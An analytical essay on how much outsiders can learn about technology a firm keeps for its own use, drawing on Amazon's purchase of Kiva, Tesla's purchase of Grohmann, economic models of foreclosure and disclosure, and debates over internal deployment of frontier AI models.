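# What Outsiders Can Observe When One Firm Keeps Automation Capabilities to Itself

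## What a sale reveals and what captive use hides

A company that makes and sells warehouse robots inevitably reveals what they can do. Buyers see a price and a data sheet, use the machines in their own warehouses, and talk about the results. If the largest user then buys the company and ends all sales, the machines may keep working and improving, but hardly anyone outside the new owner can say how well. This is roughly what happened when Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012. Such an arrangement is called captive deployment, which means that a technology is used only inside the firm that owns it. External release means any sale, licence or public access that lets outsiders use the technology.

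AI companies now face the same choice with software. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than those they have released. People in both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies do, outsiders will have to judge those models without using them.

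### What stops when sales stop

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) names five sources of outside knowledge about an AI system on the market: its entry into the market, user reports, analysis by researchers, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors. According to the paper, internal use generates none of these. For machines and software together, a practical list of sources would be prices, specifications, customer reports, independent tests, reverse engineering and complaints to regulators. When sales stop, some of these disappear and others survive in a weaker form.

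When a warehouse operator buys a fleet of robots and later orders another, the robots presumably save it more than they cost, so anyone who knows the price can roughly estimate the minimum saving. Captive robots, which a firm keeps for its own use, have no sale price, and at best they appear in its accounts as equipment spending, grouped with conveyor belts and shelving.

Sellers publish specifications so that buyers can plan. Robohub's *Filling the void left by Kiva Systems' 2012 acquisition by Amazon* (2016) could list the load limits of two transporters from the robot maker Clearpath, 3,300 and 220 pounds, because Clearpath wanted buyers to know them. Such figures are the seller's own claims, and they deserve trust mainly because a buyer can check them and return the machine. A firm that keeps its machines for its own use may publish figures too, but it has no buyers to check them.

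Customers also report what the seller would rather leave out, and they can compare the product with a rival's. Once sales end, the people who know the machine are employees. Kwon and Casper's "none" is a little too strong, since employees do talk, and Mills's article depends on it. But employees usually risk their jobs by talking, and Mills's article gave only a comparison ("far more powerful") without a number.

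To test a machine independently, outsiders need the machine itself and little else from its maker. In December 2013 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, set 16 teams eight disaster-response tasks at a speedway in Florida. DARPA (2013) reported that the Japanese company SCHAFT came first with 27 of 32 points. Google had bought SCHAFT some months earlier, and according to IEEE Spectrum the company, once fairly open about its technology, had "completely clammed up" after the purchase, but DARPA still published its score. In June 2014 SCHAFT withdrew from the finals. Engadget's *DARPA's top robotics challenge contender to become a commercial Google robot* (2014) relayed the agency's explanation that the team no longer needed the funding and wanted to concentrate on its own product. SCHAFT still had a commercial robot in mind, so this was not strictly captive deployment, but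 it shows how easily an owner with money can end a series of public measurements. If SCHAFT's robot had been on sale, a tester could have bought one.

*The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* (Samuelson and Scotchmer, 2002) describes reverse engineering as getting know-how out of a human-made object. Outsiders therefore need the object, and a sale gives it to them. According to IPWatchdog (2017), a site on intellectual-property law, a secret that buyers can easily discover from the product is lost at once. Anyone is allowed to work out a secret that is harder to discover, though not in order to copy a patented invention. A seller can limit this by licensing the product on terms that forbid taking it apart.

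Many AI companies go further and keep the model on their own computers, so customers can only send it requests. Competitors can still learn from the model through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this can spread capabilities even from models whose inner workings stay closed. If the model is captive, competitors have no outputs to train on.

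A regulator may first learn that a machine exists when a buyer complains that it is faulty. When a firm keeps the machine for its own use, the most likely complainants are its workers, who will complain about an injury or a dismissal and may not mention the technology behind it.

### Capability, scale and effects

Even a full set of these signals would leave gaps, because "how good is it?" can be a question about capability, scale of use or effects. Capability is what a system can do under good conditions. Scale of use is how many robots the owner runs, or how much of the work it has handed over to them. Effects are what that use does to costs, output, jobs or injuries.

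A tool's capability and use can be poor guides to its effect on productivity, as AI-written code shows. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the most advanced model succeeded 80% of the time on coding tasks that take human experts an hour and ten minutes, and that AI generated half of the new code at Google. The paper could not establish how directly such abilities translated into productivity, because fitting the tools into real work causes friction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up while it slowed them by 19% on complex tasks. The tools have improved a great deal since, but a capable tool in wide use can still have little effect on productivity, or even reduce it, so the success rate and the share of code written by AI don't show how much productivity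 changed.

Two papers support including the phrase "under good conditions" in the definition of capability level. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Ordinary test scores instead measure average performance, including runs that failed for incidental reasons such as a broken connection. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for measuring the best case, with people stepping in to clear such obstacles, because what works only in favourable conditions today may soon be widespread. Measuring it early would give firms, institutions and policymakers time to prepare.

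Best cases are hard to find, so most evidence about capability sets only a lower bound. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain why in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A system that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure may only mean that the tester prompted it badly or supplied poor tools.

Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. On one benchmark it exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A second group, Project Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) described the point as commonplace.

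People outside OpenAI ran both of those tests, which they could do because OpenAI sold access to the model. Perhaps the largest contribution of a sale is that outsiders keep testing, which raises the known minimum capability towards the true level. With a captive system, the known minimum stays where the owner's last disclosure left it, and the owner chooses what to disclose.

### Who wants to know

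Competitors most want to know whether a capability is possible and whether matching it would be profitable. Erik Nieves, the founder of a robotics startup, told Robohub that Google's 2013 purchase of Industrial Perception, whose software let robots recognise and grasp random objects, had held back the development of such technology, and that the company's work was "no longer visible to the market". He did not say whether Google had improved the technology or shelved it, which a competitor would need to know.

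Before regulators can ask how dangerous a system is, they have to know that it exists and who runs it. Kwon and Casper point out that this problem is circular, because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) add in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that governments have a strong interest in how much autonomy internally used AI models have and what controls exist to prevent incidents. Regulators can do their job even if they receive this information in confidence.

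Researchers mostly cannot keep what they learn confidential, because their job is to publish, and whatever they publish also reaches the firm's competitors. They also need figures they can compare across firms and years, so an annual data series is more useful to an economist studying jobs than a single impressive demonstration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies must sometimes limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, but notes that these limits make independent study harder.

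### What counts as captive

Trade secrecy and captive deployment often go together, but trade secrecy restricts information while captive deployment restricts use. Sierra IP Law's *Reverse Engineering* summarises the US federal definition of a trade secret as information that has value because it is not generally known or readily ascertainable by proper means, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A firm can sell a product for decades while keeping secret how the product is made. It can also reserve a system for its own use without hiding that the system exists. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) mentions TestGen-LLM, an AI system that Meta used only internally, for Instagram and Facebook, and that outsiders know about from an academic paper.

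A product awaiting launch can look just as opaque. At a trade fair in 2016, the startup 6 River Systems, founded by former Kiva executives, took a booth but did not show even a photograph of its robot. But a firm that plans to sell must eventually talk to buyers, so outsiders get the signals late. A prototype on a test bench is still in development, whereas a system that already does the firm's own work is in captive deployment, even if the firm plans to launch it next spring. Outsiders have no sure way to tell beforehand whether that launch will come.

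Release to a few selected partners is harder to classify as internal or external. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) compares several definitions. One still counts a system as internal when a few outside experts have access, while Meta's covers only models available exclusively to its own personnel. External release includes any licence that lets outsiders use the technology, so a release to ten partners counts as external, as does Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners in April 2026. But such a release gives outsiders few of the signals that a sale would, because the company chooses the partners and can restrict what they say, and a rival cannot buy a copy.

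Internal deployment is a company's captive use of an AI system it developed, including for research. This follows the common definition from Stix and colleagues, which requires the system to be available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock and colleagues reject the word "exclusively". They argue that a model that helps to build its successor poses much the same problems of control whether or not the public can also use it, and they would call models available only to their developer "unreleased models".

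When a firm keeps a model to itself, outsiders lose a good deal of evidence about its capability, because customers can test a model that is on sale. They lose much less evidence about the scale and effects of the firm's own use, because even customers of a coding model cannot see how much of the developer's work it does. The developer may also use a different version from the one it sells. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) extend "internal use" to released models that staff run with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

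### Why frontier models start out captive

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability existing at the time. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and then refines it with further training. The developer's staff can start using the model once this training ends, but releasing it to the public takes more work. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, says this work includes filters against misuse, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud companies, legal review, and extra training for things that customers want and researchers do not, such as designing slides. Almost every frontier model therefore has some period of internal deployment. Delaney and colleagues estimate that this period lasts weeks or months, and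 that it lasted roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4.

How staff use the model in that period can matter more than early use of most products, because the firm's business is making AI models. AI R&D automation means using AI systems to develop further AI systems. Chan and colleagues divide that work into generating and ranking research ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI can do a small part of this work, such as suggesting hypotheses, or in principle all of it, with teams of artificial researchers.

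A warehouse robot in captive use moves its owner's shelves more cheaply, while a model in captive use may help its developer build a better model sooner, which the developer can again use first. Patel therefore expects the lag before release to grow, because preparing a release takes staff time away from the next model. That argument rests on incentives, but in the record up to April 2026, Delaney and colleagues found that internal-only periods had become shorter since GPT-4. They caution that the exact length of these periods is often unknown.

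## What happened when Amazon bought Kiva and Tesla bought Grohmann

Before Kiva, a worker filling orders in a typical warehouse spent 50% to 60% of the time walking along the shelves. Mick Mountz founded Kiva in 2003 to bring the shelves to the worker instead. He had worked at Webvan, an online grocer that went bankrupt in 2001, partly because its complicated warehouse machinery made orders expensive to fill. In February 2012, a month before Amazon announced its purchase, the logistics consultancy MWPVL International published a long review of Kiva's system for possible buyers. *A Supply Chain Consultant Evaluation of Kiva Systems (Amazonrobotics)* (2012) shows roughly how much an outsider could learn while the robots were on sale.

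### Kiva on the open market

The standard robot was an orange box about a foot high. It drove under a free-standing shelf unit, lifted it with a large screw and carried it at walking pace to a worker at a fixed station. It tracked its position with cameras that read bar-code stickers placed 40 to 60 inches apart on the floor. Kiva's co-founder Peter Wurman told Scientific American that a central computer assigned the destination and the robot calculated its own route from a stored map. At the station, a laser pointed to the right item, a display showed how many to take, and the worker put them in a carton. A new shelf arrived about every six seconds.

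About 25 companies used the system at 35 sites, and the review named 20 of them. The office-supply chain Staples was the first, in 2006, and the pharmacy chain Walgreens and the clothing retailer Gap followed later. With so many users, outsiders could see how much the results varied. A worker picked 600 to 700 order lines an hour (a line is one product on one order) at Staples' Pennsylvania warehouse, but 200 to 250 at the fashion retailer Gilt. MWPVL put the usual rate for a worker with a cart at about 100 lines an hour.

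The review also gave approximate prices, which Kiva did not confirm. A large installation of 500 to 1,000 robots cost $15 million to $20 million, or roughly $20,000 to $30,000 per robot.

*Kiva's Robots Hit Their Stride…er, Slide* (Roush, 2008) reported that in April 2008 Kiva announced its 1,000th robot and a capacity of about 2,000 a year. By 2012 Kiva would not disclose how many of its robots were in use, and MWPVL estimated 5,000 to 6,000. Gilmore (2013), the editor of the trade magazine SCDigest, later quoted a former employee who said that Kiva had made about 6,000 robots in its history, which supports that estimate.

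### How the sales ended

Amazon announced on 19 March 2012 that it would buy Kiva for about $775 million in cash. In Amazon's press release, Mountz looked forward to providing "even more valuable solutions in the coming years". Kiva also said it would keep selling to other retailers, according to *The technology gap left by Amazon's acquisition of Kiva Systems* (Tobe, 2016). Customers still had reason to worry, because Kiva had to simulate a client's warehouse, including its busiest days, before it could install a system. A letter to the trade press that April, FreightWaves' *What will happen to Kiva?*, asked why any retailer would want to disclose its plans and operations to a competitor.

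For the next two years Amazon said almost nothing about Kiva, and people in the trade had to infer that sales had stopped. When Wall Street analysts asked about Kiva on earnings calls, Amazon always replied that it would let them know when it was ready. By January 2013, Gilmore wrote, the analysts seemed to have forgotten about it. Kiva had also recently been absent from ProMat, a large trade show. In December 2013 the Boston Globe reported that Kiva had not announced a new customer since the purchase and that much of its sales staff had left, though it was still hiring engineers and manufacturing staff. O'Hara's *Kiva Systems looks like it is for Internal Amazon use* quotes the report, including an unnamed customer who expected several more years of support but was already planning "for life without Kiva".

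In March 2014 Kiva had a large booth with working robots at MODEX, another trade show, and two trade magazines drew opposite conclusions about whether other companies could get its technology. Bacidore (2014), in *Amazon's Acquisition of Kiva Systems' Robots Leaves a Precarious Situation*, wrote that Amazon would make it available to "specific partners". SCDigest's *Amazon will not Make Kiva Systems Available to General Market* (2014) quoted a senior Amazon manager, who said that Kiva would serve only Amazon's own needs and that the company would look at the policy again in a couple of years. The robots were at the show to help Amazon recruit warehouse managers.

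SCDigest's version fits what followed much better. In July an executive at VF International, which had an older Kiva installation, complained in a comment on the article that Amazon would sell parts but not complete replacement robots, contrary to what it had told his company. That year Amazon also told Quiet Logistics, a Massachusetts company that packed and shipped online orders for retailers, that it could not use Kiva robots after its agreement expired. TechTarget's *How Amazon launched the warehouse robotics industry* describes that notice as the reason Quiet Logistics looked for another robot.

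The manager blamed limited capacity, and the size of Amazon's order makes this plausible. Gilmore's former employee said that Amazon was ordering 18,000 robots, three times as many as Kiva had ever made. But Amazon would have behaved the same way if it had wanted to keep the robots from its rivals. Gilmore favoured the capacity explanation but still thought it was probably no coincidence that competitors lost access.

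Amazon renamed the subsidiary Amazon Robotics in April 2015. Some accounts say August, but the evidence for April is better. Tobe gives April, and DC Velocity's *Kiva Systems to be renamed Amazon Robotics*, a news report of the change, refers to the 2014 holiday season as "this past winter", which would be an odd phrase in August. According to Tobe, Amazon stopped supporting Kiva's outside customers at the same time and encouraged anyone interested in the robots to let Amazon's warehouses handle their orders.

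### What Amazon let people see

Amazon became the main source for the number of robots it used. It first gave a count in its results for the third quarter of 2013, and stock analysts quoted that count, 1,382 robots in three warehouses, in Robohub's *Forget the octocopter, let’s talk about Kiva* (2013). Seetharaman's Reuters report, *Amazon rolls out Kiva robots for holiday season onslaught* (2014), gave more than 15,000 in ten warehouses by December 2014. Robohub's *While Amazon doubles its number of warehouse robots to 30K* (2015) gave 30,000 in 13 warehouses at the end of September 2015. In 2022 Amazon counted more than 520,000 "robotic drive units", which carry shelves, and more than a dozen other types of robot. The total in Amazon's later notice to its sellers, *There are more than 750,000 robots that sort, lift, and carry packages*, seems to include several types, so it may not be comparable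 with the 2022 number.

These are figures for scale of use, and a fleet can grow from 30,000 to 520,000 without any robot becoming better at its job.

Evidence about capability was scarcer, and some of it conflicted. Amazon first let journalists see the robots up close at the end of November 2014, at a warehouse in Tracy, California. After that tour, the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon robots speed customer orders but may lead to fewer workers* (2014) reported 3,000 robots in the building, and Seetharaman reported more than 1,500. The newspaper said each robot could lift 750 pounds, and Seetharaman said 720. Two years earlier, MWPVL had given a limit of 1,000 pounds for the standard model. It had also put the robot's weight at about 250 pounds, while both journalists wrote 320. Amazon may have changed the design or quoted a more cautious limit, which a buyer could have checked by asking for the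 data sheet.

On the same tour, Dave Clark, Amazon's head of worldwide operations, said that warehouses with robots held 50% more stock and could process some orders in 13 minutes, compared with more than an hour at older warehouses. He would not say what a robot cost. Seetharaman found a related figure in documents that Amazon had filed with local government in Florida. In June 2013 the company expected to spend about $46 million installing Kiva robots at its Ruskin warehouse, including $26.1 million for the equipment. These are among the few hard numbers about the robots that did not come from a press event.

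The most quoted saving is $22 million per warehouse, from a Deutsche Bank note of June 2016. Quartz's *Amazon is just beginning to use robots in its warehouses* described the note as based on Amazon's metrics. Business Insider's *Amazon's $775 million deal for robotics company Kiva* (2016) reported that the bank had calculated the dollar figure from Clark's statement that the robots cut operating expenses by about 20%. Seetharaman had already reported a cut of one-fifth in 2014, as a saving the robots were expected to achieve. Daily Herald's *How Amazon triggered a robot arms race* printed Clark's 20% and the bank's $22 million one after the other, so a reader could easily mistake them for two separate findings that agreed, though both came from Clark.

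Deutsche Bank also estimated that Amazon could save almost $2.5 billion by putting robots in its 110 other warehouses, or about $800 million after paying $15 million to $20 million to equip each one. The Ruskin filing makes the $800 million figure doubtful, because at $46 million per warehouse the installation would cost about $5 billion, twice the estimated saving. If the saving recurs every year, the robots would still pay for themselves in a little over two years. Ruskin may have been unusually expensive, but nobody outside Amazon had the cost of a second warehouse to compare it with.

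Shawn Milne and Michael Carroll of the brokerage Janney, who wrote the 2013 Robohub article, had used a different method. People in the industry told them that Kiva could cut a company's cost per order by 20% to 40%. They applied those percentages to their own estimate of Amazon's cost in North America, $3.50 to $3.75 per order, and calculated that Amazon would save $450 million to $900 million if the robots handled all of its orders there. Their estimate relies less on information from Amazon than the bank's does. But the percentages were presumably based on experience with the system Kiva had sold to other companies, so they would not include any later improvement.

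Amazon became more open over time, but on its own terms. The Seattle Times' *Amazon rolls out robotics at DuPont warehouse* (2015) noted the change from near silence in 2012 to guided visits for the press and local dignitaries. In March 2016 Amazon held a private robotics conference in Palm Springs and warned guests not to share details, but in 2019 it opened a version of the conference to the public. The manager who spoke to SCDigest in 2014 had revealed more about the technology itself, saying that Kiva's software had to be rewritten to work with Amazon's and that the team had lost interest in markets such as health care. Former customers would have had no other way to learn this.

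### The lag before substitutes

The Daily Herald article, from June 2016, said that a handful of startups had taken four years to be ready to replace Kiva. At least one of them did not begin until almost halfway through that period. Bruce Welty, a co-founder of Quiet Logistics, had built his business around Kiva's robots and had once joked to his board about the trouble they would be in if Amazon bought Kiva. Yet Quiet decided to develop its own robot only in early 2014. It had a prototype within a year and a working system within two. The robot business became a separate company, Locus Robotics, which TechTarget says Welty and his partner founded in 2015. In mid-2016 its robots still worked only in Quiet's warehouses, although three large retailers had signed up for trials.

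Closer substitutes were already in use abroad. The German company BLG Logistics won a national award in 2015 for a warehouse where 74 robots from the engineering group Grenzebach brought goods from 800 shelves to five picking stations. GreyOrange, a startup from India, sold what the 2015 Robohub article called "square versions of Kiva's round robots", along with shelves, stations and software. By April 2016, according to Tobe, its robots were serving large Indian online retailers such as Flipkart. The lag was therefore about three and a half years for a system very like Kiva's, at least in Germany, and a little longer for the different designs offered by American startups.

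Patents may account for some of this. The Daily Herald cites them as one reason the new robots looked different from Kiva's. A patent applies only in the country that grants it, so Kiva's patents may have kept lookalikes out of the United States more effectively than out of Germany or India, though none of these articles examined the patents.

Former customers and staff clearly took knowledge with them, but they did not use it to rebuild the Kiva robot. Locus's machine is a small wheeled base with a stand, a tray and a touchscreen. It never lifts shelves. It drives to a worker who covers one zone of the warehouse, shows which item to load, and moves on once the worker has loaded it. Siegel (2015), in *How Locus Robotics invented its own robot*, called it "a very different system". Welty had probably learned from Kiva which parts of the work were worth automating, and he could learn that by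 using the robots without knowing how to build one.

Kiva's staff knew much more about the engineering, and Amazon kept Kiva's senior people for a while, with nearly all of the major executives still there in March 2014. SCDigest noted that buyers often give such executives three-year contracts, which in this case would have ended in 2015. By April 2016 former Kiva executives had raised $6 million for their startup, 6 River Systems. They too made something different, a self-driving cart that helps workers pick and sort items. In 2019 the e-commerce company Shopify bought 6 River Systems for $450 million to improve the logistics of its new fulfilment centres.

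GreyOrange, which built the closest imitation, may not have needed insiders. Neither Tobe nor Robohub connects the company with former Kiva staff or customers, and Kiva had spent six years showing its basic scheme to potential buyers. A competitor that started in 2012 knew that the idea worked and that large retailers had paid for it, and could read about the floor stickers and the lifting screw in MWPVL's review.

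Amazon's scale was much harder to match. Around 2020 Rian Whitton, an analyst at ABI Research, told TechTarget that Amazon had well over 200,000 mobile robots in use and that nearly half of the world's mobile robots were in its warehouses. These figures don't show whether a Locus robot was by then better or worse than one of Amazon's, and only Locus had customers who could give an opinion.

### Tesla and Grohmann

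Tesla took much less time to end outside work at Grohmann Engineering, which it agreed to buy in November 2016. Grohmann designed and built automated production lines in Prüm, a small town in western Germany. Drives & Controls put its 2015 revenue at €123 million. It had about 700 employees, according to Reuters' *How Tesla Is Trying to Avoid Labor Unrest in Germany* (2017), and had helped Daimler and BMW build factories for electric-car batteries. Its other clients included the parts maker Bosch, the chip maker Intel and Tesla itself. Outsiders could compare Kiva's sites because Kiva had sold much the same system to everyone, but Grohmann fitted its lines to each client's product, so a client would mostly have known its own.

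The purchase closed on 3 January 2017. In February, according to Electrek's *Tesla breaks down its $135 million acquisition of Grohmann Engineering* (2017), Tesla began to drop Grohmann's other clients so that the whole firm could work on production lines for the Model 3, Tesla's new mass-market car. The founder, Klaus Grohmann, left on 31 March. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that he had clashed with Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, over the treatment of clients such as Daimler and BMW. DW's *Grohmann ousted at Tesla* (2017) printed this account alongside Tesla's, which was that he had been preparing to retire and that both sides thought the time was right "given the change in focus to Tesla projects". Uwe Herzig, who headed the works council, the elected body that represents employees, recalled an assurance in November that everything would stay the same.

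The clients seem to have learned of the change largely from the press. BMW said in May that it had received no formal notice and believed Grohmann would honour its obligations, and Daimler said it expected suppliers to fulfil their contracts. Tesla answered that it had been in contact with every client for weeks and was working out "individual solutions", according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's German Subsidiary Didn't Warn Clients It Was Ending Contracts*. The details of those solutions, and their cost to Tesla, would have been useful evidence of how much the clients depended on Grohmann.

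As a publicly traded company, Tesla had to publish some details of the deal. Tesla's *10-Q* (2017), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, gives the price as $109.5 million. Of this, Tesla assigned $12.5 million to Grohmann's developed technology and $3.2 million to its customer relations. Another $40.1 million was goodwill, the part of a price that exceeds the value of the assets a buyer can identify, which Tesla attributed mainly to expected synergies and to the staff. These were preliminary estimates by Tesla's management. Management also gave the customer relations a useful life of six years, although Tesla was dropping the customers that same quarter.

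The filing lists another $25.8 million for people who stayed for 36 months. Tesla ended that scheme and paid out all of the money in the first quarter, when Klaus Grohmann left, but gave no reason in the filing. Electrek also reported from the filing that Grohmann's engineering services brought in $22.4 million of revenue. Tesla otherwise included Grohmann's results in those of its car business rather than showing them separately, because they were "not material". They were small compared with Tesla's car sales, regardless of how much Grohmann's work helped the factories.

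In January 2020 Michael Brecht, head of the works council at Grohmann's former client Daimler, told Manager Magazin that Tesla's purchase of Grohmann was one reason Daimler was struggling to meet demand for batteries. Electrek's *Mercedes-Benz admits Tesla’s acquisition of automation firm affected its battery production* (2020) reported the interview and added that Grohmann had apparently been helping Mercedes-Benz build production lines for battery modules and packs. German media had also blamed a shortage of cells from LG Chem. Daimler partly denied that it had cut production, and said it still planned to build about 50,000 EQC electric cars that year.

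Brecht spoke for the employees, and the article doesn't estimate how much of the delay came from losing Grohmann. If he was right, Daimler had not fully recovered in three years, which suggests that Grohmann was hard to replace. This is evidence about Grohmann's work as a supplier to Daimler, before Tesla bought it. Electrek argued that Grohmann had enabled Tesla to increase Model 3 production and had perhaps saved Tesla. This is possible, but the article includes no measurement of what Grohmann's lines could do, and output depends on much besides the machines.

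### How far two purchases can take the argument

Sales sometimes continue after such a purchase. In September 2014 the German robot maker KUKA bought Swisslog, a supplier of warehouse automation, for $357 million. Swisslog's CarryPick robot moved shelves to workers much as Kiva's had. It was still on sale in Europe in 2016, so Tobe could report that it lifted a shelf with four clamps and steered by white lines on the floor. KUKA's business was selling automation, so it had little reason to keep the robot to itself. Two purchases that ended sales and one that did not are too few to show which outcome is more common.

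Outsiders also probably know more about Kiva and Grohmann than about most captive technology, because both had customers who complained when they lost their supplier and because journalists follow Amazon and Tesla closely. A firm that builds a machine in its own workshops from the beginning has no former customers, and the public may never hear of the machine. The time competitors needed to catch up is also atypical, because they could study the product before it left the market.

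Even well-informed outsiders' knowledge goes out of date. Former customers knew Kiva's system as it stood when Amazon bought it, and a pick rate from Staples in 2012 was little help in judging what Amazon had ten years later. By 2022 Amazon was describing Proteus, a robot that moves freely among workers, and Cardinal, an arm that takes a package from a pile, reads the label and places it in a cart. Amazon wrote that it was testing a Cardinal prototype on packages of up to 50 pounds, but did not say how often the arm dropped them.

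## Why firms stay silent and how fast their technology leaks

After Amazon and Tesla bought the companies that supplied their machines, they stopped supplying other firms and disclosed little about what the machines could do. Economists have mostly studied these two decisions separately. Work on vertical foreclosure explains when a firm gains by refusing to sell, and models of voluntary disclosure explain when it gains by keeping quiet.

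### Why an owner stops selling

Riordan (2005) defines vertical integration as the organisation of successive production processes within a single firm. Amazon integrated vertically when it bought a company that made robots it used. Vertical foreclosure happens when the integrated firm denies its rivals the supplier's goods or makes those goods more expensive for them.

Critics such as the legal scholar Robert Bork doubted that this was much of a threat. If a retailer with a tenth of its market buys a firm that makes a tenth of all warehouse robots, other makers still supply the other nine-tenths. The retailer also loses the profit on every robot it refuses to sell, so refusing is worthwhile only if it gains more than that elsewhere.

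Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990), in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure*, showed how a firm could gain by withholding an input from a rival. In their model, two suppliers compete to serve two manufacturers, which keeps the input's price low. One manufacturer then buys a supplier and stops it from selling to the other manufacturer. The remaining supplier no longer faces competition and raises its price, so the other manufacturer's costs go up and it loses sales to the integrated firm. The price increase is limited because the other manufacturer could respond by buying the remaining supplier. The argument's weak point is that the integrated firm has to keep refusing to sell, even though it could profit by slightly undercutting the remaining supplier once the price has risen.

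Hart and Jean Tirole (1990) considered a supplier that sells privately to several competing firms. The supplier finds it hard to keep its product scarce, because after each sale it is tempted to sell a little more to someone else. Buyers foresee this and pay less. If the supplier merges with one of the buyers, extra sales to the others reduce its own profits, so it is no longer tempted to make them. Hart and Tirole also considered supplies that are scarce to begin with. A firm may then buy the supplier to secure its own share, and its rivals go short anyway. Foreclosure can therefore be "a consequence or a purpose, or both" of the purchase.

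The disagreement over Kiva is about motive. Amazon's manager blamed limited capacity, but an owner that needs the whole output behaves much like one that wants to hurt its rivals. The two motives should still lead to different behaviour in a few situations.

One way to tell whether an owner is short of capacity or trying to handicap rivals is to look at how it treats customers who are not rivals. An owner short of robots turns everyone away, while an owner that only wants to handicap other retailers has no reason to refuse a hospital. Kiva's team lost interest in health care after the purchase, and Tesla dropped Grohmann's other clients generally, including chip makers that don't compete with it. Both facts favour the capacity explanation. The Quiet Logistics case counts against it, because extending the company's agreement would have required few if any new machines, though it would have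 taken up support staff.

A shortage should also ease as the factory grows. Amazon had more than 520,000 drive units by 2022, nearly 90 times as many as Kiva had made before the big order, but there were no reports that it had resumed outside sales. This is only weak evidence against the capacity explanation, since Amazon's own warehouses multiplied too.

Better evidence would come from prices. An owner that is only short of capacity should accept an offer that exceeds what the robots are worth in its own warehouses, or license another factory to make them. And if Kiva's exit from the market worked as Ordover and colleagues' model describes, the remaining robot makers should have raised their prices afterward. Outsiders rarely see such offers or prices. Competition authorities can demand the documents, and their best chance is when they review the purchase. In a case Riordan describes, the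 US Department of Justice approved the door maker Premdor's merger with its supplier Masonite on condition that one of Masonite's plants went to a new entrant, so an independent source of supply remained.

An owner may also stop selling because a competitor can take apart any machine it sells. In that case, refusing to sell is part of deciding what to disclose.

### When silence counts as bad news

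In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published an argument that firms should hardly ever be able to hide anything. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explain it with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students above 3.8 show theirs to employers. An employer will assume that a silent student has an average of about 2.9, halfway between 2.0 and 3.8, so every student above 2.9 now does better by showing the grade. Once they do, employers will assume that a silent student has about 2.45, and students above 2.45 will show their grades too. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until only the weakest student has nothing to gain by disclosing.

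The argument assumes that the student knows the grade, that the employer knows this, that the student can prove the grade at no cost but cannot lie about it, and that everyone wants to look as good as possible. These are strong assumptions, and a firm with a captive technology may fail to meet several of them. The most studied failure is that disclosure has a cost.

Proprietary cost is what a firm loses when a disclosure helps its competitors. Ronald Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) defines proprietary information more broadly, as information whose disclosure lowers the present value of the firm's cash flows. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a fixed cost of disclosure is enough to stop the unravelling. Firms with good enough news pay the cost and disclose, and the rest stay silent. The higher the cost, the better the news has to be for a firm to disclose it (Richardson,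 *Discretionary Disclosure*, 2001).

### A worked example

Let v be the capability of a firm's technology, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the firm knows v, but outsiders know the rest of this setup. They estimate v, and the firm's payoff rises one for one with their estimate. The firm can prove the exact value of v, which subtracts 0.2 from its payoff, or stay silent with no deduction. It cannot lie or disclose partial information about v. Let m be outsiders' estimate of v when the firm stays silent.

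A firm with capability v gets v − 0.2 if it discloses, where 0.2 is the cost of disclosure, and m if it stays silent, where m is outsiders' estimate of a silent firm's capability. It therefore discloses when v is above the cut-off T = m + 0.2 and stays silent when v is below it. Silent firms are spread evenly between 0 and T, so their average capability is T/2, and sensible outsiders set m = T/2. Substituting this into T = m + 0.2 gives T = T/2 + 0.2, so T = 0.4 and m = 0.2. More generally, a disclosure cost of c gives a cut-off of 2c, which reaches 1 at c = 0.5, where no firm discloses.

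Now suppose the firm wants to look weak, perhaps to avoid attracting competitors, so its payoff falls one for one with the estimate. Its payoff is −v − 0.2 if it discloses and −m if it stays silent, so it discloses only when v is below the cut-off T = m − 0.2. Silent firms lie between T and 1, so their average is m = (1 + T)/2. Solving T = (1 + T)/2 − 0.2 gives T = 0.6, or 1 − 2c in general, and m = 0.8.

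Outsiders who hear nothing should therefore estimate 0.2 if they know the firm wants to look strong, and 0.8 if they know it wants to look weak.

Outsiders often don't know which motive a firm has. Suppose they think the two motives are equally likely, and let m = 0.5 be their estimate of a silent firm's value. A firm that wants to look strong then stays silent if its value is below 0.7, and one that wants to look weak stays silent if its value is above 0.3. Silent firms average 0.35 with the first motive and 0.65 with the second. Each motive produces silence 70% of the time, so the two groups count equally and the overall average is 0.5, which matches the estimate. No other value of m does. Silence is more common than when outsiders know the motive, at 70% of firms rather than 40%, but their estimate is still 0.5, as it was before they asked. They can only infer that very high and very low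 values are a little less likely.

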